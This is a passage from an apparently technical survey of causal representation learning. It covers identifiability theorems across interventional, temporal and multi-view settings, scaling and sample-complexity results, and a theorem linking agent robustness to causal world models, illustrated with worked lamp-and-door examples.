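Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, do not require separate interventions. Every mechanism may change in every environment, as long as the graph and the mixing function stay the same. Their main theorem assumes linear mixing and linear causal relations among the latents, with non-Gaussian noise. Linear ICA can then recover the noise terms in each environment, and the learner compares how the formula for each noise term varies across environments. If a latent has no causes, the formula for its noise term changes only in scale. Each direct cause adds one direction in which the formula can vary, so the learner can recover the graph by counting these directions.

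The latents themselves remain partly mixed. A variable may be mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also acts directly on all of the variable's effects. In a chain A → B → D, replacing B by B + A would add an arrow from A to D, so the graph rules out the replacement. If A already acts on D, the replacement adds no arrow and the data cannot exclude it. A variable with causes but no effects always meets the condition. If the finger pushes the block and the block affects nothing else, the data cannot distinguish the block's position from a mixture of the block's and finger's positions.

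Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable in their setting, and that it remains for nonparametric models even with many soft interventions on single variables. In simulations, their algorithm recovered about 80% of the graphs exactly. Its errors on the latent variables were small up to the permitted mixing, but much larger when measured against the true values of the affected variables.

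Ng and colleagues (2025, slightly revised 2026) obtain the same kind of recovery with any smooth, invertible mixing function. They assume that each latent is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and their proof recovers the graph from the bottom up. If a latent has no effects, the log density is quadratic in it, so certain third derivatives are zero. This helps identify the last variable in the causal order. The learner uses second derivatives to find which variables this variable depends on directly, then sets it aside and repeats the process. The environments must change the derivatives of the latent density, up to third order, in enough independent ways. Causally linked latents in a linear Gaussian model can never meet this condition, because all third derivatives of their log density are zero.

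The table gives the main requirements and leaves out the finer regularity conditions. "Any" mixing means any smooth, invertible function.

| Result | Environments | Latents | Mixing | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | One hard intervention per latent | Linear | Linear | Graph; latents up to order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | One soft intervention per latent | Linear | Linear | Ancestor relations; latents mixed with ancestors |
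| Ahuja and colleagues | One fixed value per latent | Any distribution | Polynomial | Latents up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | One hard, random intervention per latent | Linear Gaussian | Any | Graph; latents up to order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | One soft intervention per latent | Linear Gaussian | Any | Ancestor relations |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two hard interventions per latent, known pairs | Nonparametric | Any | Graph; latents up to order and separate transformations |
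| Varıcı and colleagues | Two hard interventions per latent, unknown pairs | Nonparametric | Any | Graph; latents up to order and separate transformations |
| Bing and colleagues | Fixed values for several latents at once | Nonparametric | Linear | Latents up to order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Hard interventions on several latents at once | Additive noise | Linear | Graph; latents up to order and scale |
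| Varici and colleagues | Soft interventions on several latents at once | Nonparametric | Linear | Ancestor relations; latents mixed with ancestors |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Any sufficiently varied changes | Linear, non-Gaussian | Linear | Graph; some latents mixed with direct causes |
| Ng and colleagues | Any sufficiently varied changes | Additive Gaussian noise | Any | Graph; some latents mixed with direct causes |

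### Are such environments realistic?

Jin and Syrgkanis object that clean interventions are hard to obtain in the problems CRL is meant to solve. When the latent variables are unknown, it is unclear how anyone could intervene on just one of them, and even someone who could might be unable to cut it off from its causes. Squires and colleagues concede part of this. In their example, the latent variables describe the state of a cell, and each environment exposes the cell to a different small molecule. Their assumptions require each molecule to disrupt one mechanism completely and leave the others unchanged. They don't expect every molecule to be this selective, and suggest filtering for those that are.

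Ng and colleagues base three requirements for a realistic theorem on the objection. The theorem should allow soft interventions, allow several targets at once, and assume no knowledge of the targets or of which environments share them. They judge that most earlier results fail at least one requirement, while their own theorem and Jin and Syrgkanis's linear theorem meet all three.

This answers the objection as stated, but part of the difficulty remains in the new assumptions. The theorems require sufficiently varied changes instead of clean interventions, but they define "sufficiently varied" in terms of latents that the learner has not yet found. They still assume that every environment shares one mixing function, which a new camera or a different laboratory instrument could change. The graph must also stay the same, yet Jin and Syrgkanis themselves mention a report that perturbations of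 single cells can sometimes reverse an arrow.

The older assumption has the advantage that it can be checked to some extent. In the linear model, an intervention on a single latent must change the inverse covariance by a matrix of rank 1 or 2. Squires and colleagues built a statistical test for this, and in their simulations it reliably separated data that fit the model from data that did not. With more than two latents, an experimenter can therefore discover from the sensor data alone that an intervention was less selective than intended.

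## Proofs for time series and paired views

The theorems so far treat each environment as a collection of separate images. In a video, the images come in order and causes come before their effects, so an arrow between one frame and a later one must point forward, and its direction does not have to be learned. The previous frame can also serve as the extra variable u in iVAE, because it is known and shifts the distribution of the present latents.

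### A lamp and a door on film

Suppose a camera films a room with a lamp and a door. L is the lamp's brightness and D the door's opening, both measured from their averages. With invented numbers,

L_t := 0.9 L_{t−1} + U_L

D_t := 0.5 D_{t−1} + U_D

where t counts frames and the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1, drawn afresh for each frame.

Time series avoid much of the difficulty that iVAE had with causally linked variables. The lamp and the door could influence each other from frame to frame and still be independent once we know the previous frame, because all the influence comes from that frame. This requires every effect to take at least one frame. If opening the door trips a switch and the lamp lights up before the next frame, the theorems below for videos do not apply. iCITRIS, an extension of one of the methods, allows such instantaneous effects.

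### Using only the past

*Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves two theorems that need no record of interventions. In the first, the latents can depend on the past in any smooth way, but the noise must change between known regimes, such as day and night. The theorem requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different regimes for n latents, or five for the lamp and the door. The second needs no regimes but requires linear dependence on the past and noise with a sharper peak than a Gaussian. In both cases, the data determine the latents up to order and a separate transformation of each. Tests of conditional independence then recover the causal graph, as long as the latents have no hidden common causes.

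In *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022) obtained the same kind of recovery without requiring regimes or linearity. Their condition concerns the log density of each latent given the previous frame, log p(S_i,t | S_{t−1}). The slope and curvature of this function with respect to S_i,t may both change with the past. Each of the n latents has two lists, one of how the slope responds to each past variable and one of how the curvature does. These 2n lists must be linearly independent as functions of the past.

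The lamp and the door fail this test. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the log density of L_t is −(L_t − 0.9 L_{t−1})²/2 plus a constant. Its slope depends on the past, but its curvature is always −1, so the second list contains only zeros. A rotation by 45 degrees shows the consequence. With S′_1 = (L + D)/√2 and S′_2 = (D − L)/√2, the same video follows

S′_1,t := 0.7 S′_1,t−1 − 0.2 S′_2,t−1 + V_1

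S′_2,t := −0.2 S′_1,t−1 + 0.7 S′_2,t−1 + V_2

and the new noise terms V_1 and V_2 are again independent with variance 1. The rotated model fits every frame as well as the true one. The reason is the same as for the second room whose lamp was only brighter on average, since here too the past shifts only the means. If the spread of each variable's noise also depended on the past, for example because a bright lamp flickers more, the curvature would respond and the condition could hold.

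### Preferring few arrows

The rotated model has more dependencies than the true one. Each of its coordinates depends on both coordinates in the previous frame, which makes four arrows between frames instead of two. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2022), Lachapelle and colleagues use this kind of difference to choose a representation. Their method favors the one in which the latents depend on as few past latents and as few actions as possible.

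Actions matter because the past alone may not distinguish the true model from the rotated one. If the lamp and the door both had the coefficient 0.7, the rotated model would also have only two arrows. But suppose the learner also sees a signal whenever someone presses a button that brightens the lamp. The button needs one arrow in the true model, to the lamp, but two in the rotated model, because there it shifts both coordinates.

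The principle fails if mixing two variables adds no arrows, as happens when both depend on the same past variables and the same actions. According to *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on learning from a robot's actions, the theorem therefore requires that no two variables have the same set of direct causes. This is a strong requirement in a scene where many objects affect one another.

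### Known targets at each step

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) replaces the sparsity assumption with more supervision. At each time step the learner receives the image and a record of which variables were just intervened on, but not the values those variables took. The interventions can be soft, and several can happen at once.

CITRIS is a VAE with more coordinates than it should need. During training, it assigns each coordinate to a variable or to a leftover block. To predict the coordinates assigned to the lamp, the model may use the whole previous frame but only the lamp's entry in the record. Predicting a coordinate that mixed the lamp with the door would generally require both entries, so the model would do it badly. One variable can occupy several coordinates, which suits quantities such as a position in space or a rotation with two angles.

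The recovered variable may contain less than expected, because it includes only what the interventions change. In the paper's example, a ball moves within one of two boxes, and an intervention carries it to the other box without changing its position relative to the box. The method can then assign which box the ball is in to the ball's variable, and its position within the box to the leftover block. Lippe and colleagues call the part that the interventions change the minimal causal variable. This may be enough for an agent that needs to identify what it can control, but the variables then depend partly on which actions are available.

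### Unlabelled actions

BISCUIT covers a case that is usual in robotics, where the command sent to the robot is known but the variables it affected are not. The learner receives the images and the command, such as the robot's motor angles. The method assumes that each variable has only two mechanisms, one for when the robot acts on it and one for when it does not. An unknown on-or-off switch selects between them. The switch can depend on the previous frame as well as the command, since a moving arm hits a door only if the door is in its way.

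This version of the lamp and door example assumes that an action on either variable raises it by 1, and it ignores the preference for few arrows. For a fixed previous frame, each true variable has two possible averages. Apart from scale, the rotated coordinates are the sum L + D and the difference D − L, which may each have three. The table lists how far the robot's actions shift the average of each quantity.

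| What the robot does at different times | Shifts in L + D | Shifts in D − L | Recovered with known targets | Recovered with unknown targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Acts on both or neither | 0, 2 | 0 | No | No |
| Always acts on exactly one | 1 | −1, 1 | No | No |
| Acts on the lamp or on neither | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | Yes, with the door as the leftover | No |
| Acts on the lamp, the door or neither | 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
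| Acts on the lamp, both or neither | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the first four rows, an on-or-off switch can describe each rotated coordinate, so a learner without target labels cannot rule out the rotation. In the last two rows, one coordinate has three averages, which no such switch can describe. Always acting on exactly one variable does not rule out the rotation, because the door's switch is then always the opposite of the lamp's. The general rule in BISCUIT is that no variable's switch may be a function of another's. For two variables, this rule holds exactly when at least three of the four possible combinations occur.

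Known targets help in the fourth row, where CITRIS can find the lamp as the part of the scene that responds to the recorded actions and put the door in the leftover block. But even a perfect record doesn't help separate the two if the robot always acts on both together. The CITRIS paper proves that, in general, two variables cannot be separated if they are only ever acted on jointly or are never acted on at all.

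With K variables, BISCUIT can need as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 distinct actions, which is three for the lamp and the door. The theorem also requires the effect of an action to vary enough. Either the action affects more than a variable's average value, for example by also making the door swing more widely, or the size of its effect depends on the previous frame differently for each variable. An action that resets a variable to zero can meet the second condition, because the size of the change depends on the variable's previous value.

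Lippe and colleagues tested the minimum number of kinds of action, four or five, on artificial images with six or nine latents and a robot arm. BISCUIT still recovered the latents accurately. Across their tests on these images, the switches it learned matched the true ones with an average F1 score of 98% (F1 combines missed actions and false alarms). Lachapelle's sparsity method did worse even though the data mostly satisfied its assumptions, so training may not find the solution even when a theorem applies.

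In a simulated robot task, a finger that hits a cube changes the cube's position, rotation and velocity at the same moment. This is an example of the case in the second row of the table, so Lippe and colleagues scored all three as a single variable. The collisions also break the assumption of two mechanisms, because their effect depends on the finger's speed and direction.

### Pairs that share their noise

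Paired images offer another way to separate variables. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) study pairs of images from before and after a random intervention with an unknown target. The noise stays the same, so the second image is a counterfactual version of the first. They prove that, under some further assumptions, such pairs determine the latent variables and the causal model without labels.

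To see why pairs help, suppose a sensor brightens the lamp when the door opens, with L := 0.8D + U_L, and one image shows D = 1 and L = 1, so the noise U_L is 0.2. If someone moves the door to 2 and the noise stays the same, the lamp rises to 1.8. If someone instead sets the lamp to 3, the door stays at 1. Pairs of the second kind change only one true variable but would change both rotated ones, so they distinguish the true variables from the rotated ones. Comparing the two kinds of pairs also gives the direction of the arrow, because moving the door changes the lamp's brightness, while the door stays put when someone adjusts the lamp.

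Counterfactual pairs are hard to collect outside a simulator. A second photograph taken a minute later comes with new noise; for example, a draught may have moved the door. Similarly, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that two successive video frames are not a counterfactual pair, because variables that nobody intervened on also change between them.

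### Several views of one scene

Two cameras filming a room at the same moment share part of its state without any intervention. Suppose one sees the lamp and the door, and the other sees the lamp and a window. A learner can train one encoder per camera and require part of their outputs to agree. That part cannot contain the door or the window, because each camera has information about only one of them. Two encoders that always output zero would also agree perfectly, so the shared part must keep as much information as possible.

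This method recovers the shared latents only as a block. For example, if both cameras see the lamp's brightness and colour, the output may mix the two. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues proved in 2021 that common contrastive methods, which train a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image, recover the block of latents that the alterations leave unchanged. Yao, Xu and colleagues extended the approach to several views that each show only some of the latents. If a third camera saw the door and the window, each pair of cameras would share exactly one object, so the learner could separate all three objects.

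Latents that the views do not share are generally unidentified. Yao, Rancati and colleagues give an exception, which requires the unshared latents to be independent of the shared ones and the encoder to lose no information. Causally linked latents usually fail the independence condition. In the room with the light sensor, for example, the learner could not recover the door's state by removing information about the lamp.

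### One invariance principle behind many theorems

The unification paper argues that many of these theorems, and many of those for interventions on separate batches of images, have the same structure. Some of the latents have a property that stays the same across some of the data, and the learner looks for an encoding with the same property. Between paired views, the shared latents keep their exact values. When someone intervenes on one variable, the variables that it does not affect keep their distribution. In a video, the rule for how a door changes from one frame to the next stays the same when the robot leaves the door alone.

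The general theorem mainly requires the chosen part of the encoding to satisfy the invariance and to retain all the information about the invariant latents. The learner then recovers each invariant subset as a block. Yao, Rancati and colleagues show that 30 published results are special cases, but they leave out a line of proofs that uses an auxiliary variable, as iVAE's does.

The theorem does not require the invariance to come from an intervention. A simulation tested this with a chain S_1 → S_2 → S_3 and a change called a "nintervention", which gives S_2 a new distribution and cuts the arrows into and out of it, while S_3 continues to follow the old values of S_2. No action on S_2 could do this, because S_3 would respond to the new value. The distributions of S_1 and S_3 stay the same, and a learner that required two coordinates to keep their distribution recovered them. The two learned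 coordinates together explained 86% of the variance of S_1, 87% of that of S_3 and 7% of that of S_2.

The experiment is small, with three linear Gaussian variables and three random choices of the new distribution, but together with the theorem it is good evidence that identifying the variables does not depend on causal assumptions. Those assumptions still matter for the graph, because a block containing S_1 and S_3 does not show whether either affects the other. Yao, Rancati and colleagues conclude that finding the arrows often requires interventions or assumptions about the graph.

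Causal reasoning also helps justify the invariance. The theorem assumes that the learner knows which parts of the data share a property, and that the property would break if any other latent leaked into the encoding. Someone who films a robot expects the door to behave the same way when the robot touches only the lamp, because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Without that expectation or some other known symmetry, the learner has no invariance to impose. Successful recovery is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what causes what.

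### A system that chooses its own interventions

None of these methods selects the interventions in its data. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, built a system that uses images to select the next variable to intervene on. Its task is easier than full CRL because the training images are labeled with the variables' names and values, so only the causal graph and the mechanisms are unknown.

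The main test used rendered scenes with seven variables (a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp). The system first learned to read the variables from 6,000 labelled images. It then carried out 896 interventions in a fixed rotation to calibrate its readings, so that the tilt it commanded for a domino and the tilt it read were on the same scale.

Next, the system tested for conditional independence in the ordinary images, which gave a graph with some undirected edges. In each round, the system intervened on the variable with the most undirected edges. If varying A changed B but varying B did not change A, the arrow ran from A to B.

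In three runs with different random seeds, the system recovered the true graph after 1,800 or 3,600 such interventions. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead left six edges undirected, as expected from Markov equivalence. However, with chosen targets, the system needed as many records as it did when intervening on the variables in a fixed rotation. Recovering the graph also depended on a lenient rule for accepting evidence. When Ding and colleagues required usable data from interventions at both ends of an edge, one of the three runs left all six edges undirected.

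The eight tasks also included gears, springs and a simulated robot, and the average SHD ranged from 0 on two tasks to 9 on the springs. Two earlier methods had a higher average SHD on six tasks, but Brehmer's method made fewer errors on the other two. Calibration reduced the average error in predicting how an intervention changes the other variables in only two of the three runs. A simple correction of scale and offset did about as well as the flexible curve Ding and colleagues proposed.

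## How the requirements grow with the number of variables

The worked examples so far have two or three latent variables, but a photograph of a kitchen would need many more. Whether CRL can handle that many depends on how fast the required environments, samples and computing time grow with the number of latents, and on whether the learner can infer that number.

### Counting environments

If each intervention targets a single latent variable, the learner needs about one intervention per latent variable. Buchholz and colleagues prove that with two fewer interventions than latent variables, even recovery up to a linear map, the first step of their method, can fail. Varıcı and colleagues require two interventions per latent variable when they don't restrict the form of the mixing function or the causal model.

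Interventions that fix several latents at once can do with far fewer. The exact condition of Bing and colleagues is that for any two latents, some environment fixes the first and leaves the second free, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for five latents:

| Environment | Fixes | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S_1, S_2, S_3 | S_4, S_5 |
| 2 | S_1, S_4, S_5 | S_2, S_3 |
| 3 | S_2, S_4 | S_1, S_3, S_5 |
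| 4 | S_3, S_5 | S_1, S_2, S_4 |

Only S_1 has a fixed value in both environment 1 and environment 2. With linear mixing, a combination of sensor readings that stays constant in both must therefore be S_1, up to scale and shift. Every other latent can be identified in the same way from its own pair of environments.

The condition is that the set of environments in which one latent is fixed may not contain the set for another. By Sperner's theorem, the minimum number of environments for d latents is therefore the smallest K for which K-choose-⌊K/2⌋ is at least d. Bing and colleagues give the minimum as 2⌈log₂ d⌉. One design of that size numbers the latents in binary and uses two environments per digit, one fixing the latents with a 1 in that place and the other fixing those with a 0. Their figure can be higher than the true minimum. For five latents it is six environments, but four are enough.

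| Interventions | 5 latents | 20 latents | 100 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, one per latent | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| One target, two per latent | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Several targets, random values | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Several targets, fixed values, binary design | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Several targets, fixed values, best design | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Several targets, fixed values, targets chosen by coin flips | 21 | 32 | 43 |

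The last row gives enough environments for at least a 95% chance of meeting the condition. Most of the theorems also need an ordinary environment.

The saving depends on holding the targets at fixed values. Varici and colleagues show that designs meeting the same condition can fail when the interventions set the targets to random values. A latent held fixed stops varying, which the learner can detect. A latent given random values still varies, and the learner can measure only the sum of the changes to all the targets, so it needs as many independent sums as there are latents.

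Fixing several latents exactly is difficult in an experiment. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, suggest using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb several genes at once. But in Moran and Aragam's genetic example, a latent is a programme of genes whose activity rises and falls together, and disabling a few of them may not hold the programme constant. The minimum number of interventions may also be too few in practice. On images, Ahuja and colleagues found that recovery improved as they added interventions per latent.

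### From infinite data to finite samples

A proof of identifiability assumes access to the exact distribution in every environment. In the earlier example with two sensors, the difference between the inverse covariances had eigenvalues 6 and 0, and the zero showed that the target had no causes. A finite sample might give 5.8 and 0.1, and the learner would have to decide whether the true value of the second eigenvalue is zero. With too low a threshold, it will find causes that don't exist, and with too high a threshold, it will miss weak ones. A finite-sample theorem gives a number of samples that makes the right decision likely.

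Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved the first such theorem for CRL with interventions. It allows a very general latent causal model, with linear mixing and one soft intervention per latent. The learner recovers the ancestor relations, and each latent up to a mixture with its direct causes. With d latents, a permitted failure probability δ and a permitted error ε, the sufficient number of samples N per environment grows as follows:

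Graph: N ∝ (d log(d/δ))⁴

Latents: N ∝ ((√d/ε) log(d/δ))⁴

Halving the allowed error therefore multiplies N by 16. Increasing the number of latents from 5 to 20 multiplies the bound for the graph by 256, not counting the logarithm.

These are upper bounds, so fewer samples may be enough. But they also contain constants that depend on the model, including the smallest nonzero eigenvalue that the learner must distinguish from zero, taken over all subsets of the environments. This eigenvalue makes the growth much steeper, because in simulations it shrank exponentially with the number of latent variables, and the bound rises by a factor of 16 each time the eigenvalue halves.

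Acartürk and colleagues ran simulations with three, five or ten latent variables, up to 15 sensors, and about 300 to 100,000 samples per environment, drawing 100 linear Gaussian models for each combination. They recovered the correct graph less often as the error in the estimated scores grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of deciding which eigenvalues are zero. They estimated the scores with a formula for Gaussian data instead of the general estimator in the theorem, so the experiment does not test the fourth-power rate.

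Lee and colleagues obtain a better rate by making stronger assumptions, namely that the latents depend linearly on one another, that the mixing is linear, and that each intervention fixes several unknown targets. Their method counts the directions in which the sensor readings vary. In the design with four environments, environment 3 leaves S_1, S_3 and S_5 free, and environment 4 leaves S_1, S_2 and S_4 free. The readings in these two environments therefore share only one direction of variation, the column of the mixing matrix for S_1. Comparing the number of shared directions across sets of environments also reveals which variables each intervention targets.

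The graph requires one more piece of data, a second version of the ordinary environment in which the noise variance of each latent has changed by a different factor. With p sensors, N samples in total and at most r free latents in any intervened environment, the theorem gives

average error per column of the mixing matrix ≲ √(r log(pN)/N)

weakest causal coefficient needed for an exact graph ≳ √(d² log(pN)/N)

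where ≲ and ≳ leave out constant factors. Both results hold with probability at least 1 − 1/(pN). Halving the error in the mixing matrix now takes about four times as many samples. Going from five latents to 20 takes about 16 times as many for the graph, although the full theorem has further terms that can raise this, such as the largest number of direct causes of any latent.

The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the sensors add no noise. Without noise, fixing a latent removes all variation in one direction, whereas noisy sensors would add a little variation back in every direction. The constants are also unspecified and the main text includes no simulations, so an experimenter with 20 latents cannot determine from the theorem whether they need 5,000 samples or 5 million.

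### Computing time

Searching for unknown targets can require much more computation as the number of latents grows. When interventions have several targets at once, Varici and colleagues look for whole-number combinations of score differences that isolate single latents. In the worst case, there are 625 candidates for four latents and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for eight. Accuracy also fell in their simulations, which used 100,000 samples per environment. With hard interventions and ten sensors, going from four to eight latents raised the average structural Hamming distance (SHD) about thirteenfold, from 0.75 to 9.7, while the expected number of true edges rose less than fivefold, from 3 to 14.

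Discrete latents have a similar problem, because d on-or-off variables have 2^d joint states. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that needs a separate cluster of data for each state and whose published code supports at most five latents. With thirteen latents, the earlier method would need up to 8,192 clusters. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting each latent add its own effect to a measurement, so a measurement that depends on three latents needs four coefficients.

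There are also too many possible graphs to list. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues instead give every possible arrow a probability and adjust all the probabilities together by gradient descent. For 100 latents and five past time steps, that means 50,000 probabilities, which a computer can handle easily, but training may settle on a poor solution.

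### The largest experiments

Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025) used this approach in the largest credible case from 2025 or 2026, *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*. They simulated time series on a grid, with up to 100 latents representing climate patterns in different regions. The true graphs for 100 latents had between 100 and about 5,050 expected arrows. The method recovered these graphs with high F1 scores and without interventions.

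The test was favourable in several ways. Hickman and colleagues supplied the true numbers of latents and arrows, and the data were linear. The method also assumes that each measurement depends on only one latent, which makes the task close to dividing a map into regions and finding which regions' pasts help predict the others. This assumption is reasonable for a map on which every location belongs to one region, but Brouillard and colleagues accept that it may not suit images.

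| Study | Data | Most latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | Simulated climate-like series | 100 | High F1 for the graph |
| Bing and colleagues | Simulated, linear mixing, fixed values | 30 | MCC close to 1 |
| Lippe and colleagues (BISCUIT) | Rendered images of a simulated kitchen, with robot actions | 18 | Accurate recovery of the latents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated on-or-off latents | 13 | SHD of 1 to 14, with 81 true edges |
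| Buchholz and colleagues | Simulated, nonlinear mixing | 10 | MCC 0.98; SHD 1.6, with about 20 true edges |
| Varici and colleagues | Simulated, linear mixing, several random targets | 8 | MCC 0.87; SHD 9.7, with about 14 true edges |

Bing and colleagues scaled to 30 latents, but they used 30 environments rather than a number that grows logarithmically with the number of latents. Their setting was also close to the easiest version of the problem, because each environment fixed all the latents but one, so its data revealed a single column of the mixing matrix.

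The number of latents is only a rough guide to difficulty. With yes-or-no measurements and 7,000 samples, Zhang and colleagues' method made an average of 5.8 errors on a graph with seven latents, but 2.9 on a chain of ten. Still, most of the cases with more than ten latents rely on linear mixing, discrete latents or one latent per measurement. BISCUIT is the exception. It used images rendered from 18 latents, but it also used the order of the frames and a record of the robot's actions. None of these experiments used photographs of a real scene.

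### When the number of latents is wrong

Nearly all these experiments give the learner the correct number of latent variables. If the mixing is linear and the sensors are noiseless, the learner can find this number by counting the directions in which the readings vary, but otherwise it has to guess.

Guessing too few variables forces some of them to share a coordinate. In the earlier model of a finger pushing a block, the two positions had equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The single coordinate (F + B)/√2 captures 90% of their total variance, so a model with one latent could reconstruct the scene fairly well, but it could not represent moving the block while the finger stays still. Guessing too many variables can be harmless if the spare coordinates stay at zero or duplicate others, which Bing and colleagues' definition of recovery allows. It does harm if an agent changes one copy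 of the finger's position and the decoder uses the other.

*Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025) recommends choosing the smallest sufficient number of latents. This rule is difficult to apply because what counts as sufficient depends on how much loss is acceptable. In the example of the finger and the block, one latent is sufficient if a 10% loss is acceptable. The paper also reports that recovery declined with many latents even in simulations, and attributes the decline to optimization.

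Few studies directly test what happens when a method assumes the wrong number of latent variables. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) varied both the true and the assumed number from zero to four. It inferred the causal direction between two measured variables with hidden common causes, which is an easier task than full CRL. Accuracy was generally highest when the two numbers matched. Zhang and colleagues leave estimating the number to future work, and *SCDM* (2026), a method for large time series, treats a wrong number of latent variables as outside its scope.

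### One graph for everything, or only a part

These difficulties support the broader objection that a single causal graph for open-ended data is impractical. Suppose a household robot needed 10,000 latent variables. The best design with fixed values would take only 16 environments, but a typical environment would have to hold about half of the variables constant. At Lee and colleagues' rate, learning the graph would also take about 4 million times as many samples as learning a graph of five latents.

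A further objection is that open-ended data have no fixed set of variables. The theorems assume the same latents in every environment, but when a cup breaks, the positions of a dozen pieces replace the position of the cup. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, notes that a learner must determine which latents the observations distinguish before it can determine which latents cause which. If the set of latents changes from scene to scene, the causal graph changes too.

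A natural reply is that only the part of the representation relevant to the task has to be causal. Schölkopf and colleagues already accepted that the right level of detail depends on the task. Recovering only the relevant part is possible in at least one setting. Suppose only S_1 to S_5 matter out of 100 latents, the mixing is linear, and the four environments above leave the other 95 free to vary. A combination of readings that is constant in environments 1 and 2 still cannot include any of the 95, so it must be S_1. The number of environments needed therefore depends on the five relevant latents, not on all 100. This is less clear with soft interventions, because a recovered latent may be mixed with its ancestors, some of which may lie outside the relevant part.

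Robustness is harder to achieve, because the variables left out must not change in ways that matter. The model of altitude and temperature that worked in Austria and Switzerland failed in northern Norway because it left out latitude, which had not mattered until then. Data from several environments can reveal such an omission if the mechanism for temperature differs between them, but the omitted variable must have varied during training. A partial graph is therefore a reasonable aim for a robot in one factory, where engineers can list what is likely to change. It is much less dependable for a system that has to work anywhere, since nobody can say in advance which variables the graph should include.

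## Whether robustness requires a causal model, and whether a causal model gives it

Mathematics can partly establish whether an agent must have a causal model to cope with many distribution shifts, and whether having one is enough.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, took up both. Their agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. A policy is the rule by which the agent decides. The regret of a policy is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy available:

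δ = E[utility of the best policy] − E[utility of the agent's policy]

If a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an agent that guesses right 70% of the time when the best achievable rate is 75% has a regret of 0.05.

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables. Setting X to 1 is a local intervention, and so is adding 3 to X. A mixture of local interventions carries out one of several at random, with fixed probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove three results:

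- If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly.
- If its regret is at most δ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow linearly with δ, and the graph may lack weak arrows.
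- Conversely, a causal model that includes all common causes determines the best policies under all soft interventions, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Small errors in the model cause a regret that grows linearly with them.

The results about what can be learned from an agent's policies assume that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, and they hold only for "almost all" environments. In one exception, X changes the spread of Y but not its average, and the agent's utility depends only on the average, so no shift in X changes the best decision.

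### Reading a probability off a guess

Suppose an agent guesses whether a variable Y is 0 or 1 without seeing it, and earns 1 for a correct guess. A second variable, X, is also 0 or 1 and may affect Y. An observer wants to know P(Y=1 given do(X=1)), the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. If the agent guesses 1 after do(X=1), the observer learns only that this probability is at least one half.

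To measure it, the observer mixes do(X=1), with weight p, and do(Y=0), with weight 1 − p. Now Y can be on only when do(X=1) comes up, so

P(Y=1) = p × P(Y=1 given do(X=1)).

A zero-regret agent guesses 1 when the product of p and the unknown probability is above 0.5, and 0 when it is below. As the observer lowers p from 1, the guess flips at p = 0.625. The product is 0.5 at that point, so the unknown probability is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

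When X is off, the agent guesses 0, so the observer mixes do(X=0) with do(Y=1) instead. If the guess again flips at 0.625, Y is on with probability 0.2. Switching X on therefore raises the probability that Y is on from 0.2 to 0.8, so X affects Y.

Data from a single environment would not have determined the direction of this arrow. If Y affected X instead, Y would still be on half the time after X was switched on. An agent that wrongly assumed this would guess 0 at p = 0.9, where Y is actually on 72% of the time, and its regret would be 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44.

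An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch decisions anywhere between p = 0.594 and p = 0.656, so the observer could place the probability only between 0.76 and 0.84. If X raised the probability of Y only from 0.48 to 0.52, the agent could ignore X and never lose more than 0.04. This is why weak arrows can be missing from the recovered graph.

### How much the premises demand

The set of shifts is enormous, because hard interventions can set every variable at once and mixing them can produce any joint distribution. Few real systems have to handle so many shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but how much depends on the shifts. If Y is on with probability 0.9 when X is on and 0.6 when X is off, an agent that only faces interventions turning X on or off can guess that Y is on both times without knowing anything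 about X. The full set also omits some shifts that matter in practice, such as biased selection of cases, or a change in the variables themselves, as when a cup breaks.

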